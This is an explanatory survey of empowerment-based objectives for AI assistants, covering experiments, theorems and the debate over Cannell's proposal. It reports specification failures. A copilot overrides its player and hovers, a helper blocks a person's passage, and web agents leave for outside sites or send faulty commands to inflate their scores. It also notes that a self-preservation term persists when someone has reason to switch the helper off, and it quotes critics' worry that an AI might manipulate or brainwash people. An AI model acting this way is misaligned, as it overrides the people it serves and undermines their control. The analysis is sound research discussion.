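Both copilots earned a reward for landing in the right place, so this is good evidence that an options bonus improves an assistant that already has a suitable task, but weaker evidence that the bonus would be enough by itself. When Du and colleagues set the weight on the bonus, $c_{\text{emp}}$, too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

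### Choice

AvE needs a simulator in which to play out the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from watching alone. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and measure its choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader might be $n$ steps from now, given its policy $\pi_L$:

$$DC_L^n(s^t) = \left|\text{range}(S^{t+n}|s^t)\right|$$

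Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is:

$$EC_L^n(s^t) = H(S^{t+n}|s^t)$$

Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and assumes that each action leads to a different state. The entropy of the next state is then the entropy of the leader's next action:

$$IC_L(s^t) = H(\pi_L(a|s^t))$$

Immediate choice is by far the easiest to compute, but it can be misleading. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. How likely it is to take each action depends only on the differences between the actions' values. A leader with four equally valuable actions therefore has 2 bits of immediate choice, whether the actions are all good or all bad.

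The state usually includes the helper as well as the leader, which creates another problem. Suppose that after $n$ steps the leader is equally likely to be in any of four cells and the helper in any of eight. Together they have 5 bits of entropy, of which 3 come from the helper's own wandering. A helper that earned all 5 bits could raise its score by moving about more unpredictably, without doing anything for the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the measure on the helper's actions $A_A$ over the same steps:

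$$EC_L^n = H(S^{t+n}\,|\,s^t,\pi_L,A_A)$$

This equals the joint entropy of the future state and the helper's actions, minus the entropy of those actions. If each of the helper's eight cells corresponds to one sequence of actions, the result is $5 - 3 = 2$ bits, which is the leader's share. In their grid experiments, the helper estimated this quantity by recording how the leader moved and assuming that the helper itself would stay where it was for the next $n$ steps. It then learned the policy that maximises the leader's discounted future choice:

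$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_A^t\, C_L(s^t)$$

Here $C_L$ is any of the three measures, and $\gamma_A$ is the helper's discount factor.

### Doors, apples and pursuers

Franzmeyer and colleagues began with two small grids. In both, the leader first learned to fetch an apple while the helper moved at random, and the leader's policy then stayed fixed. In one grid, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers with longer horizons and a higher discount factor went to the switch and stayed there. Short-sighted helpers didn't help, and the leader never got the apple.

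In the other grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. The leader could reach the apple without help, as long as nobody stood in its way. Among helpers with a high discount factor, those with a long horizon moved aside, but one with a short horizon permanently blocked the entrance to the passage. It did this because the leader would have had few options inside.

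A helper trained on the leader's own reward succeeded in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an AvE helper with horizons from 1 to 12 steps, but it both opened the door and kept out of the passage only with a two-step horizon.

In larger environments, helpers were trained to maximise the leader's immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. The leader had 55% of the maximum immediate choice with a cooperative partner, compared with 19% with a partner that moved at random. A reliable partner lets the leader head for any of several apples, instead of leaving it waiting beside one with only one sensible action. Helpers trained to maximise the leader's choice eventually did about as well as helpers that shared the leader's reward, and far better than helpers that moved at random or maximised the variety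 of states visited.

In a game of tag, three pursuers chased the leader, and three helpers could get in the pursuers' way. Helpers rewarded for giving the leader more choice learned to block the pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than with any other kind of helper, including those that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the amount of choice the leader has changes at every step, while a helper that shares the leader's reward learns mainly from the rare moments when a pursuer catches the leader.

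In the last environment, which had no space to move through, a helper handed out one unit of each of three resources per round to two consumers. Each consumer disliked one of the resources, but the helper didn't know their preferences. When the helper distributed resources at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed. When it maximised their choice, the failure rate fell to between 7% and 8%. A helper trained directly to reduce failures did no better, at 8%.

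These results support using choice as a stand-in for reward, but only the smaller experiments tested a helper that learned by watching how much choice the leader had. In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, to keep estimation errors out of the comparison.

### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a measure that would work in richer environments, where a program cannot search through everything a person might do. Their answer was effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour and involves no maximisation over possible behaviour:

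$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+|s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant, $a_t^H$ is the person's action, and $s^+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. The assistant tries to maximise how much the person's present actions affect what happens later.

These measures differ on the four reliable doors and the random room used earlier. The table gives one-step values in bits.

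| Measure | Picks evenly among four doors | Picks one door 70% of the time, the others 10% each | Always picks the same door | Presses four buttons evenly in the random room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of discrete choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Entropic choice | 2 | 1.36 | 0 | 2 |
| Immediate choice | 2 | 1.36 | 0 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment | 2 | 1.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

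Unlike the three measures of choice, effective empowerment does not increase with randomness. But it shares their other weakness, because it is zero for someone who always takes the same door, even though the other three are open.

To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The network sees a present situation together with a state that really followed it, mixed in with states that followed other situations, and learns to give the real pair the highest score. They trained two such scores. The first uses the current state and both agents' actions, and the second leaves out the person's action. The difference between the two approximates

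$$\log\frac{P(s^+|s,a^H)}{P(s^+|s)}$$

for a given assistant action, and this difference is the assistant's reward. If a later state has a probability of 0.8 after what the person just did but 0.2 on average over everything they might have done, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 2 bits.

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects effective empowerment to what people want. It says that, for a sufficiently long horizon,

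$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}^\gamma(\pi_H)$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over many possible reward functions and $\beta$ measures how reliably a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better action. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, and for a given $\beta$ the guarantee doubles when effective empowerment quadruples. The theorem does not say that every increase in empowerment raises the person's reward, because a minimum can rise while the actual value falls.

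It also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, so that no state is more likely to be desirable than any other. The second is that the person has some chance of reaching every state from the starting point. Real people's wishes are far from uniform, and many real choices close off some states for good.

On Du and colleagues' grid, AvE and the new method both did well with two blocks, although the new method learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then ran tests in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate people. The table shows the scores in three kitchens.

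| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

AvE never beat the random assistant, and reward inference did clearly worse than the random assistant in the cramped room, so the random assistant is the harder baseline to beat. Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by about 20% to 40%. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

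The method requires observing the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also point out that a designer could reverse the objective's sign and build an agent that minimises someone's empowerment. Used normally, the objective counts only the assisted person's empowerment, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping a user in this way can disempower a bystander.

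### Language models that leave decisions to the programmer

A coding assistant often starts with a useful suggestion, then continues into code where it has to guess what the programmer wants. The programmer accepts the whole block and then spends time fixing the wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used effective empowerment to teach a language model when to stop.

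In their set-up, the state is the text of the program so far, and the programmer's action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The empowerment of that action can be no greater than its entropy:

$$I(\ell_{n+1}^H;\ell^+|\ell_{1:n}) \leq H(\ell_{n+1}^H|\ell_{1:n})$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the existing text, $\ell_{n+1}^H$ is the programmer's next token and $\ell^+$ is the later text. If the next token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer hardly any influence over the program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and leave the rest to the programmer.

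Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, cut each one at a random point and asked a language model $\hat{\pi}$ how likely it found the text that followed. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total improbability stayed below a threshold $\eta$:

$$i^* = \max\left\{i : -\log\hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}|\ell_{1:n}) < \eta\right\}$$

A threshold of 0.32 corresponds to a probability of about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.81 and all four have 0.41, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

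This is a rough approximation, because text can be unpredictable without being important. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "result", and the program would work the same either way, but the method would still treat the name as a decision worth leaving to the programmer. The method needs no ratings or feedback, so it is easy to apply to any large collection of human writing.

Ellis and colleagues first tested their assistants with simulated programmers on 554 competitive programming problems. With the language model Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and a trained Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems. With the best alternative assistant, which learned to copy the next 20 tokens of a solution, the pair solved 7.0%. When a larger model was the programmer, the pair solved 28.2% with the trained assistant and 17.0% with the best alternative.

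Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without an assistant and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was the trained model, with a looser threshold of 4. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers had picked this pair after a pilot study.

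| Result | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in enjoyment was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have enjoyed it more just because it interrupted less. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally few, equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points would show whether the choice of stopping point matters to people. The simulated tests did include assistants trained on fixed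 or random lengths, which did worse.

The same problem arises when a coding agent carries out a whole task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such agents should find the points where a task could reasonably proceed in different ways and let the user choose. It also argues that researchers lack a principled way to find these points. Ellis and colleagues' threshold is one candidate, but they tested it only on short competition problems.

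### Estimating options from text

To reward an assistant for a person's options in conversation or on the web, a program has to estimate those options from text. Simple counting fails because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, even though they describe the same one. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) solve this by turning each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. They then use contrastive learning, much as Myers and colleagues did. On a small grid with reworded descriptions, their estimate was off by about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

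They measured the effective empowerment of language models acting as agents, to test ability without having to write test tasks. On three of the four kinds of simulated website they tried, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, although each comparison involved only four models. Empowerment rose sharply when an agent found and entered a valid password, so measuring it might help detect when an agent gains more access than its designers intended.

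The exceptions matter more if the estimate is to be used as a reward. On shopping sites, higher empowerment did not go with higher reward, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one model had a high empowerment score partly because in 40% of its runs it left for outside websites, such as the real Reddit, where it saw many new pages and did nothing useful. In a customer-service test that all the models mostly failed, the smallest models invented faulty commands, got back a variety of error messages and had the highest empowerment scores. An assistant rewarded for a user's empowerment over text could similarly earn reward by giving varied but useless replies that depend on what the user types.

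Newer estimators can handle larger worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) count the skills an agent can carry out from a given state. A skill is a learned way of acting whose results can be told apart from those of other skills. One policy learns the skills, and another learns to reach states where many of them work. In Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way gathered resources, made tools and built shelters at night when enemies appeared.

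These agents increased their own options, and Ji, Lin and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent empowered over its health would get credit for being able to make itself ill. A helper that counted every aspect of a person's state would have the same problem, since it would value the person's ability to go hungry.

### A room with one exit

Franzmeyer and colleagues' blocked passage shows how a helper that counts people's options can stop them from doing what they want. To see why, suppose a person is standing in a hall of nine by nine cells, outside a study whose only door is in the middle of one wall. The study is three cells deep, with a desk at the far end where the person wants to work. At each step, they can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. A helper controls the door and maximises the logarithm of the number of cells that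 the person can reach in three steps.

With the door shut, the person can reach 16 cells, or 4 bits. Opening it adds the three cells of the study, which makes 19 cells, or 4.25 bits. A helper that considers only the present moment therefore opens the door. But the person will then walk in, and from the desk they can reach only four cells, or 2 bits. If they would otherwise wait outside, the discounted totals are

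$$V_{\text{shut}} = \frac{4}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{open}} = 4.25 + 3.58\gamma + 2.81\gamma^2 + \frac{2\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}$$

A higher discount factor gives more weight to the person's future, and this moves the helper towards shutting the door. With a discount factor of 0.1, opening the door scores 4.64 and shutting it scores 4.44, so the helper opens it. With a discount factor of 0.7, opening scores 10.4 and shutting scores 13.3, so the helper keeps the person out.

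As in the experiment, a longer horizon can correct this. Within 15 steps, the person can get from the desk to all 84 cells of the hall and study. Someone shut out of the study can reach only the hall's 81. The helper now prefers to open the door, but only by about 0.05 bits.

But this correction works only if the helper measures what the person could do. Entropic choice and effective empowerment depend on what the person actually does, so a person who sits down at the desk and stays there scores zero on both, whatever the horizon. The same person would score 2 bits for a single step if they paced outside a shut door, choosing evenly among their four available moves.

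| Measure | At the desk, door open | Outside, door shut | Helper's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable cells, three steps | 2 bits | 4 bits | Shut |
| Reachable cells, 15 steps | 6.39 bits | 6.34 bits | Open |
| Entropic choice, one step | 0 bits | 2 bits | Shut |
| Effective empowerment, one step | 0 bits | 2 bits | Shut |

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid, entropic choice with a long horizon did not cause this problem, but their leader's policy was partly random. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly argues that an agent searching for cheese would have no empowerment if it always went for the cheese and researchers measured only the empowerment it actually uses.

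A longer horizon also fails when the person cannot return to the options they had before. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child. The parents will have fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having a child for that reason.

### Having options and using one

These failures all arise because options are most valuable before someone has decided what to do, and acting on a decision usually means giving some of them up. A helper rewarded at every step for a person's options gains reward by bringing the person to the point of decision, but may lose reward when the person acts on the decision.

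In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use a hiker on a mountain to illustrate the difference between ordinary and effective empowerment. A hiker who maximises ordinary empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails are available, and stays there. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment goes down different trails. Ji and colleagues call the first "being in control" and the second "actively exerting control". A guide that maximised the hiker's ordinary empowerment would help them up the mountain and then try to keep them at the peak.

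An agent at the peak of empowerment is still well prepared for whatever task comes next, an old idea that Ji and colleagues make precise. Suppose the agent learns which states carry rewards only after it has arrived somewhere, and then uses whichever of its skills earns the most. They prove that its average reward is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between its skills and its future states. The proof assumes a finite set of states, all equally likely to be rewarding.

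Ji and colleagues also show where that idea fails. A state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two places can have more empowerment than one from which it can less reliably reach any of three, even though the second state leads to more reward on average. And if some states matter more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily high while the agent gains almost nothing from it, because it controls only things that don't matter.

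In worlds with continuous positions, a person can also have high empowerment from choices they hardly care about. Someone who could place a cup in any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment. A helper could raise that number further without making the person better off. Song and colleagues make a similar point about salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals.

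### What goal inference does better and worse

When the person walks towards the study door, a helper that infers goals becomes more confident that they want to go in, and opens it. It also wastes less effort than an empowerment assistant on options that nobody will use, which is why the person in Du and colleagues' grid reached their goal in 2.6 steps with good goal inference and 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

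An agent that infers a person's goal may be overconfident in its guess. In that experiment, the success rate fell from 100% to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list of candidates. If there is a 10% chance that the list is incomplete, goal inference saves roughly two steps but should fail in about 4.5% of cases. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an assistant that fetches tools, but not for a wheelchair that might trap its user. A confident guess is also harder to justify because people's goals change and people sometimes act against them.

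Language models have made goal inference easier, because an assistant can ask users what they want. *InfoPO* (2026) trains agents by rewarding questions and actions that produce useful information about the user's goals. Like effective empowerment, its reward is a form of mutual information, but between the user's feedback and the agent's next action. It therefore rewards the user's influence over the agent rather than over the world.

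*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask about unclear requests and then tested it with people. Its results were closer to what people had in mind than the untrained model's. Conversations were longer, averaging 267 words instead of 195, but people finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534. Ellis and colleagues worry that questions interrupt people's work, but these figures suggest that good questions can save more time than they take. Asking does not help much when people cannot say what they want, or when an assistant must act faster than they can answer, as in Lunar Lander.

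Du and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. In their grid, an assistant that had put a block on the person's goal could have switched to empowerment, which would have led it to move the block away. An assistant at the study door could switch in the other direction, keeping the person's options open while their goal is unclear and dropping that objective once they choose.

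## Combining an agent's own options with other people's

A helper rewarded only for someone else's options places no value on its own options. It might drain its battery opening one more door for a person, and then be unable to open any others. Several researchers have therefore had agents maximise a mixture of their own empowerment and other people's. The designer must then decide how much each should count.

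### Coupled empowerment maximisation

Most companions in video games follow hand-written rules, so they behave badly in situations that the programmers did not foresee. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a companion that could cope with levels, or even whole games, that a computer generates. (An NPC is a non-player character.) They gave it three duties:

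1. Keep the player alive and able to play.
2. Support the player without getting in the way, and stay where support is possible.
3. Stay alive and able to act, so as to go on supporting the player.

The companion has no separate rule for each duty. It picks the action $a$ with the highest score on

$$\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_P|a] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_T|a] + \alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_C|a]$$

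Here $\mathfrak{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}_C$ is the companion's. The middle term, $\mathfrak{E}_T$, is transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later senses. The weights are 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion. The player's next move is unknown, so the companion averages each term over the player's possible moves.

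The transfer term keeps the companion where it can affect the player. This is usually nearby, but a companion that could only operate computer terminals might help more by staying at a distant terminal and unlocking doors.

### The companion in the dungeon

The test was a simple dungeon game in which the player, the companion and their enemies took turns to step, shoot or wait. The companion looked two moves ahead. Its own sensor did not detect the player's condition, so without the other two terms it would have ignored the player's death.

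When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion shot the enemy first. It did so whenever it gave the player's empowerment any positive weight, even if the enemy was no threat to the companion. At first this worked only if the companion looked ahead more steps than the player had health points left. In many games a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so its empowerment stays high until it dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making a character's actions more likely to fail as its health fell.

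In a second scene, the player walked down a narrow corridor. A companion with a transfer weight of at least 0.3 followed, whereas one that counted only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the room. The formula did not specify that the player was friendly, so the companion treated being shot by the player as no less likely than any other event and kept out of the player's line of fire. The researchers had to make it disregard moves by the player that would probably kill it.

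The last scene put both characters in danger. When the player could survive a hit, the companion dodged its own attacker, let the player take the hit, and then killed the player's attacker before it could shoot again. When the player had only one health point left, the companion saved the player and died.

The researchers designed the scenes themselves, found the weights by trial and error, and used no human players. Their demonstrations show that one formula can produce all three kinds of behaviour. However, the formula didn't account for the importance of injuries or the player's good intentions, so the researchers had to add both by hand.

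### Reversing the sign

A companion paper, *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016), gives a more general version in which the other agent's empowerment can count for or against an action. With two agents, the score is

$$\pm\alpha\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{other}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{own}}$$

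An agent that can open or lock a door without reducing its own options will open it for another agent if its objective adds the other agent's options, and lock it if its objective subtracts them. The rest of the program stays the same, including its model of what the other agent can do, so the agent can use the same information to help or to obstruct. In 2018, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius used the subtracting version for enemy characters in games.

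The 2016 paper, which contains no experiments, also describes kinder uses for reducing a person's empowerment. A drawing program might take away all but the thick brushes, or turn the canvas grey, to make a painter practise with less. The paper describes such antagonism as positive if it is temporary and benefits the painter in the long run. But an agent that minimises the painter's empowerment has no reason ever to give the brushes back. A teacher's restrictions are better described as maximising the learner's empowerment over a long horizon.

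### Giving up a resource

Guckelsberger and colleagues left shared resources, such as health packs and ammunition, for later work. An invented example shows what the weights would do. A robot has a battery that a person needs for their wheelchair. Handing it over would cost the robot 2 bits of empowerment and gain the person 3 bits. If the robot puts a weight of $w$ on its own empowerment and $1-w$ on the person's, handing over the battery changes its score by

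$$3(1-w) - 2w = 3 - 5w$$

| Weight on the robot's own empowerment | Change in score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.0 | Hands over the battery |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | Hands over the battery |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | Keeps the battery |

The robot stops helping at a weight of 0.6, although the person needs the battery just as much. A weight of zero can also leave the person worse off, because the robot may disable itself and be unable to help later. Suppose this is the robot's only battery and it holds one day's charge. Handing it over gives the person 3 bits today and stops the robot for good, while a working robot would give the person 1 bit every day. At a weight of zero, a robot that looks one day ahead hands over the battery, because 3 bits is more than 1. If it looks ten days ahead, it keeps the battery, because 10 bits over that time is more than 3.

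A helper that planned far enough ahead would protect itself for the person's sake, because losing it would leave the person with fewer options later. But computing empowerment over long horizons takes a lot of computation, and a game companion that plans only two moves ahead can't account for how its death would affect the player later. Designers therefore add a term that rewards the helper for keeping its own options open. However, this term still applies when the helper is no longer useful to anyone, or when someone has good reason to switch it off.

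### Social and team empowerment

Agents that train together often learn each other's habits instead of learning to respond to each other, so they fail when a partner changes its behaviour. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, tried to prevent this by adding an empowerment bonus to the reward that a team shares for its task. One version measures how much agent $k$'s action could affect agent $j$'s next action:

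$$\mathfrak{E}_{k\to j}(s_t) = \max I(A^j_{t+1}; A^k_t|s_t)$$

The maximum is over the ways agent $k$ might act, so agent $k$ can settle into a routine without losing the bonus, as long as its partner would respond if the routine changed. A bonus for actual influence would give agent $k$ a reason to keep varying its actions. The other version, joint empowerment, measures how much all the agents together could affect the next state, and takes less computation for large teams.

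In the first task, a speaker that could see the target guided a listener that could not. In the second, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. In the third, three simulated cars shared a road. The table compares a standard team-training method with the same method plus a bonus. The bonus was transfer empowerment for the listener and joint empowerment in the other rows.

| Result | Standard training | With the bonus |
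|---|---|---|
| Listener reaches the right one of six landmarks | 40.5% | 61.1% |
| Listener hits an obstacle | 49.4% | 31.1% |
| Agents cover all three landmarks | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Agents collide on the way to the landmarks | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Cars collide at junctions | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Cars collide on a road with obstacles | 31.9% | 12.4% |

In an easier version of the first task, with three landmarks and no obstacles, the bonus made no real difference (91.1% against 92.0%). Joint empowerment probably reduces collisions because agents that are about to collide have little room to manoeuvre. The results are good evidence that the bonus helps a team that already has a common goal. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar partners, because van der Heiden and colleagues did not test any. The bonus also does not make agents considerate, since it rewards any dependable reaction and the task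 reward has to select the useful ones.

Clements and Polani, in *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents*, go further and treat a whole team as one agent. They simulated a simplified version of Ultimate Frisbee, with two teams of two on a 20 by 20 grid. A player in open space can reach 25 cells in three steps, which gives 4.64 bits of empowerment. A player holding the disc can throw it to any of the 399 other cells, which gives 8.64 bits, so players near a fallen disc picked it up. They also threw it to each other, because a teammate's future throws count towards the team's empowerment. Players moved into open space and intercepted their opponents' passes too.

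Clements and Polani acknowledge that these tactics are unsurprising when the rules give a player so many more ways to throw than to move. The game had no goals to score, and each team assumed that its opponents would stand still. Team empowerment is also limited as a model of helping because it doesn't measure how options are divided between teammates. Two teammates who are far apart and can each reach 25 cells have 625 joint outcomes, or 9.29 bits, the sum of their separate scores. The total would be the same if one of them had all 625 options and the other could not move.

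### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders, and must protect itself. Earlier laws take priority over later ones. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) point out that robots cannot apply a word like "harm" when even lawyers disagree about what it covers. They propose replacing each law with a quantity that a robot can calculate.

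| Law | Quantity that the robot maximises |
|---|---|
| First: protect humans | The human's empowerment |
| Second: obey humans | Transfer empowerment from the human's actions to the robot's sensor |
| Third: protect itself | The robot's own empowerment |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment moves into the beam, but only when the person is close enough to get past it within the horizon. The robot also avoids standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

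In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close. Its own empowerment falls near the person, but transfer empowerment rises around the edge of the shutdown zone, because there the person can stop the robot by taking a step. The stand-in for the second law therefore attracts the robot to a place that the stand-in for the third law makes it avoid. Salge and Polani explain that control over the robot's position is limited, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains. This is also why they measure transfer from the human to the robot, the opposite direction to the dungeon companion's, since a robot rewarded for its influence over a person would have a reason to take control from them.

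In a third simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. This gives the person a lot of influence over the robot, and they could learn to direct it with gestures. But transfer empowerment measures only how consistently the robot responds. A robot that always went left when someone pointed right would score as highly as one that always went right. The person can control such a robot once they have learned how it responds, but they can't simply tell it what to do.

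Salge and Polani do not present the three quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they expect a robot to have a main job as well. They admit several limits:

- The robot has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do. The sensors it attributes to them determine which of their abilities it protects.
- With a short horizon, a robot might stop a bullet or a fall, but it would not understand why people accept restrictions now to prevent damage later, as they do with environmental laws.
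- Long horizons and realistic robots require far more computation.
- The usual calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so it leaves out how people and robots would react to each other along the way.

Salge and Polani also found no obvious way to rank the quantities. If human empowerment always came first, the robot would nearly always find some tiny improvement to pursue and neglect the other quantities. It would let every peaceful robot on Earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. A weighted sum avoids this, but the weights are arbitrary. They conjecture that a long enough horizon would solve the problem, because a robot that maximised human empowerment over many years would have reason to stay in working order and respond to people.

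*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) reaches a similar position using active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they prefer. It proposes that a robot would learn to obey because it sees that disobedience leads to harm, and to protect itself because it can prevent harm only if it exists. Neither proposal has gone beyond toy examples, so the idea that obedience would emerge from a single objective remains a conjecture.

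### Maximising humanity's empowerment

The most ambitious version of the idea comes from Jacob Cannell's post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which proposes that a highly capable AI should maximise the empowerment of humanity. The argument runs as follows:

1. Because of instrumental convergence, wealth, health, knowledge and influence help people with almost any goal.
2. A highly capable AI will need some way to estimate empowerment, and will have models of itself and of others.
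3. A selfish system predicts possible futures, finds itself in them and chooses the one in which it has the most empowerment. An altruistic system does the same calculation for other people.
4. Designers therefore do not need to teach an AI a detailed model of human values. They need to make it calculate empowerment for people instead of for itself.

In the comments, Cannell states the central claim mathematically. Let $V(w_t)$ be how much someone values the state of the world at time $t$, and $P(w_t)$ how much power they have in it. Cannell argues that, for a wide class of values, the plans that maximise $\sum_t\gamma^t P(w_t)$ become the same as those that maximise $\sum_t\gamma^t V(w_t)$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

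This is much stronger than Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems, which do not show what is best for any one person. Two patient people might both begin by gathering resources, but if one wants to build cities and the other wants to preserve forests, their plans have to diverge when they use those resources.

### Objections and answers

Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that an AI that maximised his power would oppose his spending it. It would do best by turning him into someone who wanted power for its own sake, whatever he had wanted at first. Salge, Glackin and Polani, who developed empowerment, had already acknowledged part of this problem. They noted that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a state that someone wants unless that state also offers many options.

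Cannell replied that power and values conflict only in the short term, and that an AI could use a learned model of human values for the short term, which is why the title includes "almost". The AI would also have to keep people recognisably themselves, or it would be empowering someone else. Steiner answered that the AI would then treat a person's identity as a constraint, and change everything about them that the constraint allowed.

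Steven Byrnes, who also discusses Cannell's ideas in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), compared two plans. An AI might spend Monday gathering resources and give them to someone on Tuesday, or it might spend Monday brainwashing that person to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes could not see how the formula would favour the first plan. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could produce wealth more effectively than any brainwashed human. People's safety then depends on which method is more efficient, and the original post describes using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit".

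Another commenter worried that the AI would stop people from committing to anything. Tourists who go down in submarines and protesters who have themselves tied to trees give up options on purpose. The commenter cited the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large. Cannell blamed the game's short horizon, arguing that landing would be the best way to keep options open if the craft had limited fuel and its crew had years of work ahead. This is a fair answer for the lander, but the commenter pointed out that too long a horizon is also a problem, because the AI would never let people spend their savings.

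Cannell also argued that much apparent spending converts one resource into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence. If so, the AI in this proposal would have to set the exchange rate between money and friendship. It would also have to decide what counts as an option at all. Byrnes asked how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Another commenter imagined an AI that forces a person to sit at a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Measured by channel capacity, that person has enormous empowerment, but they cannot use it to get anything they want.

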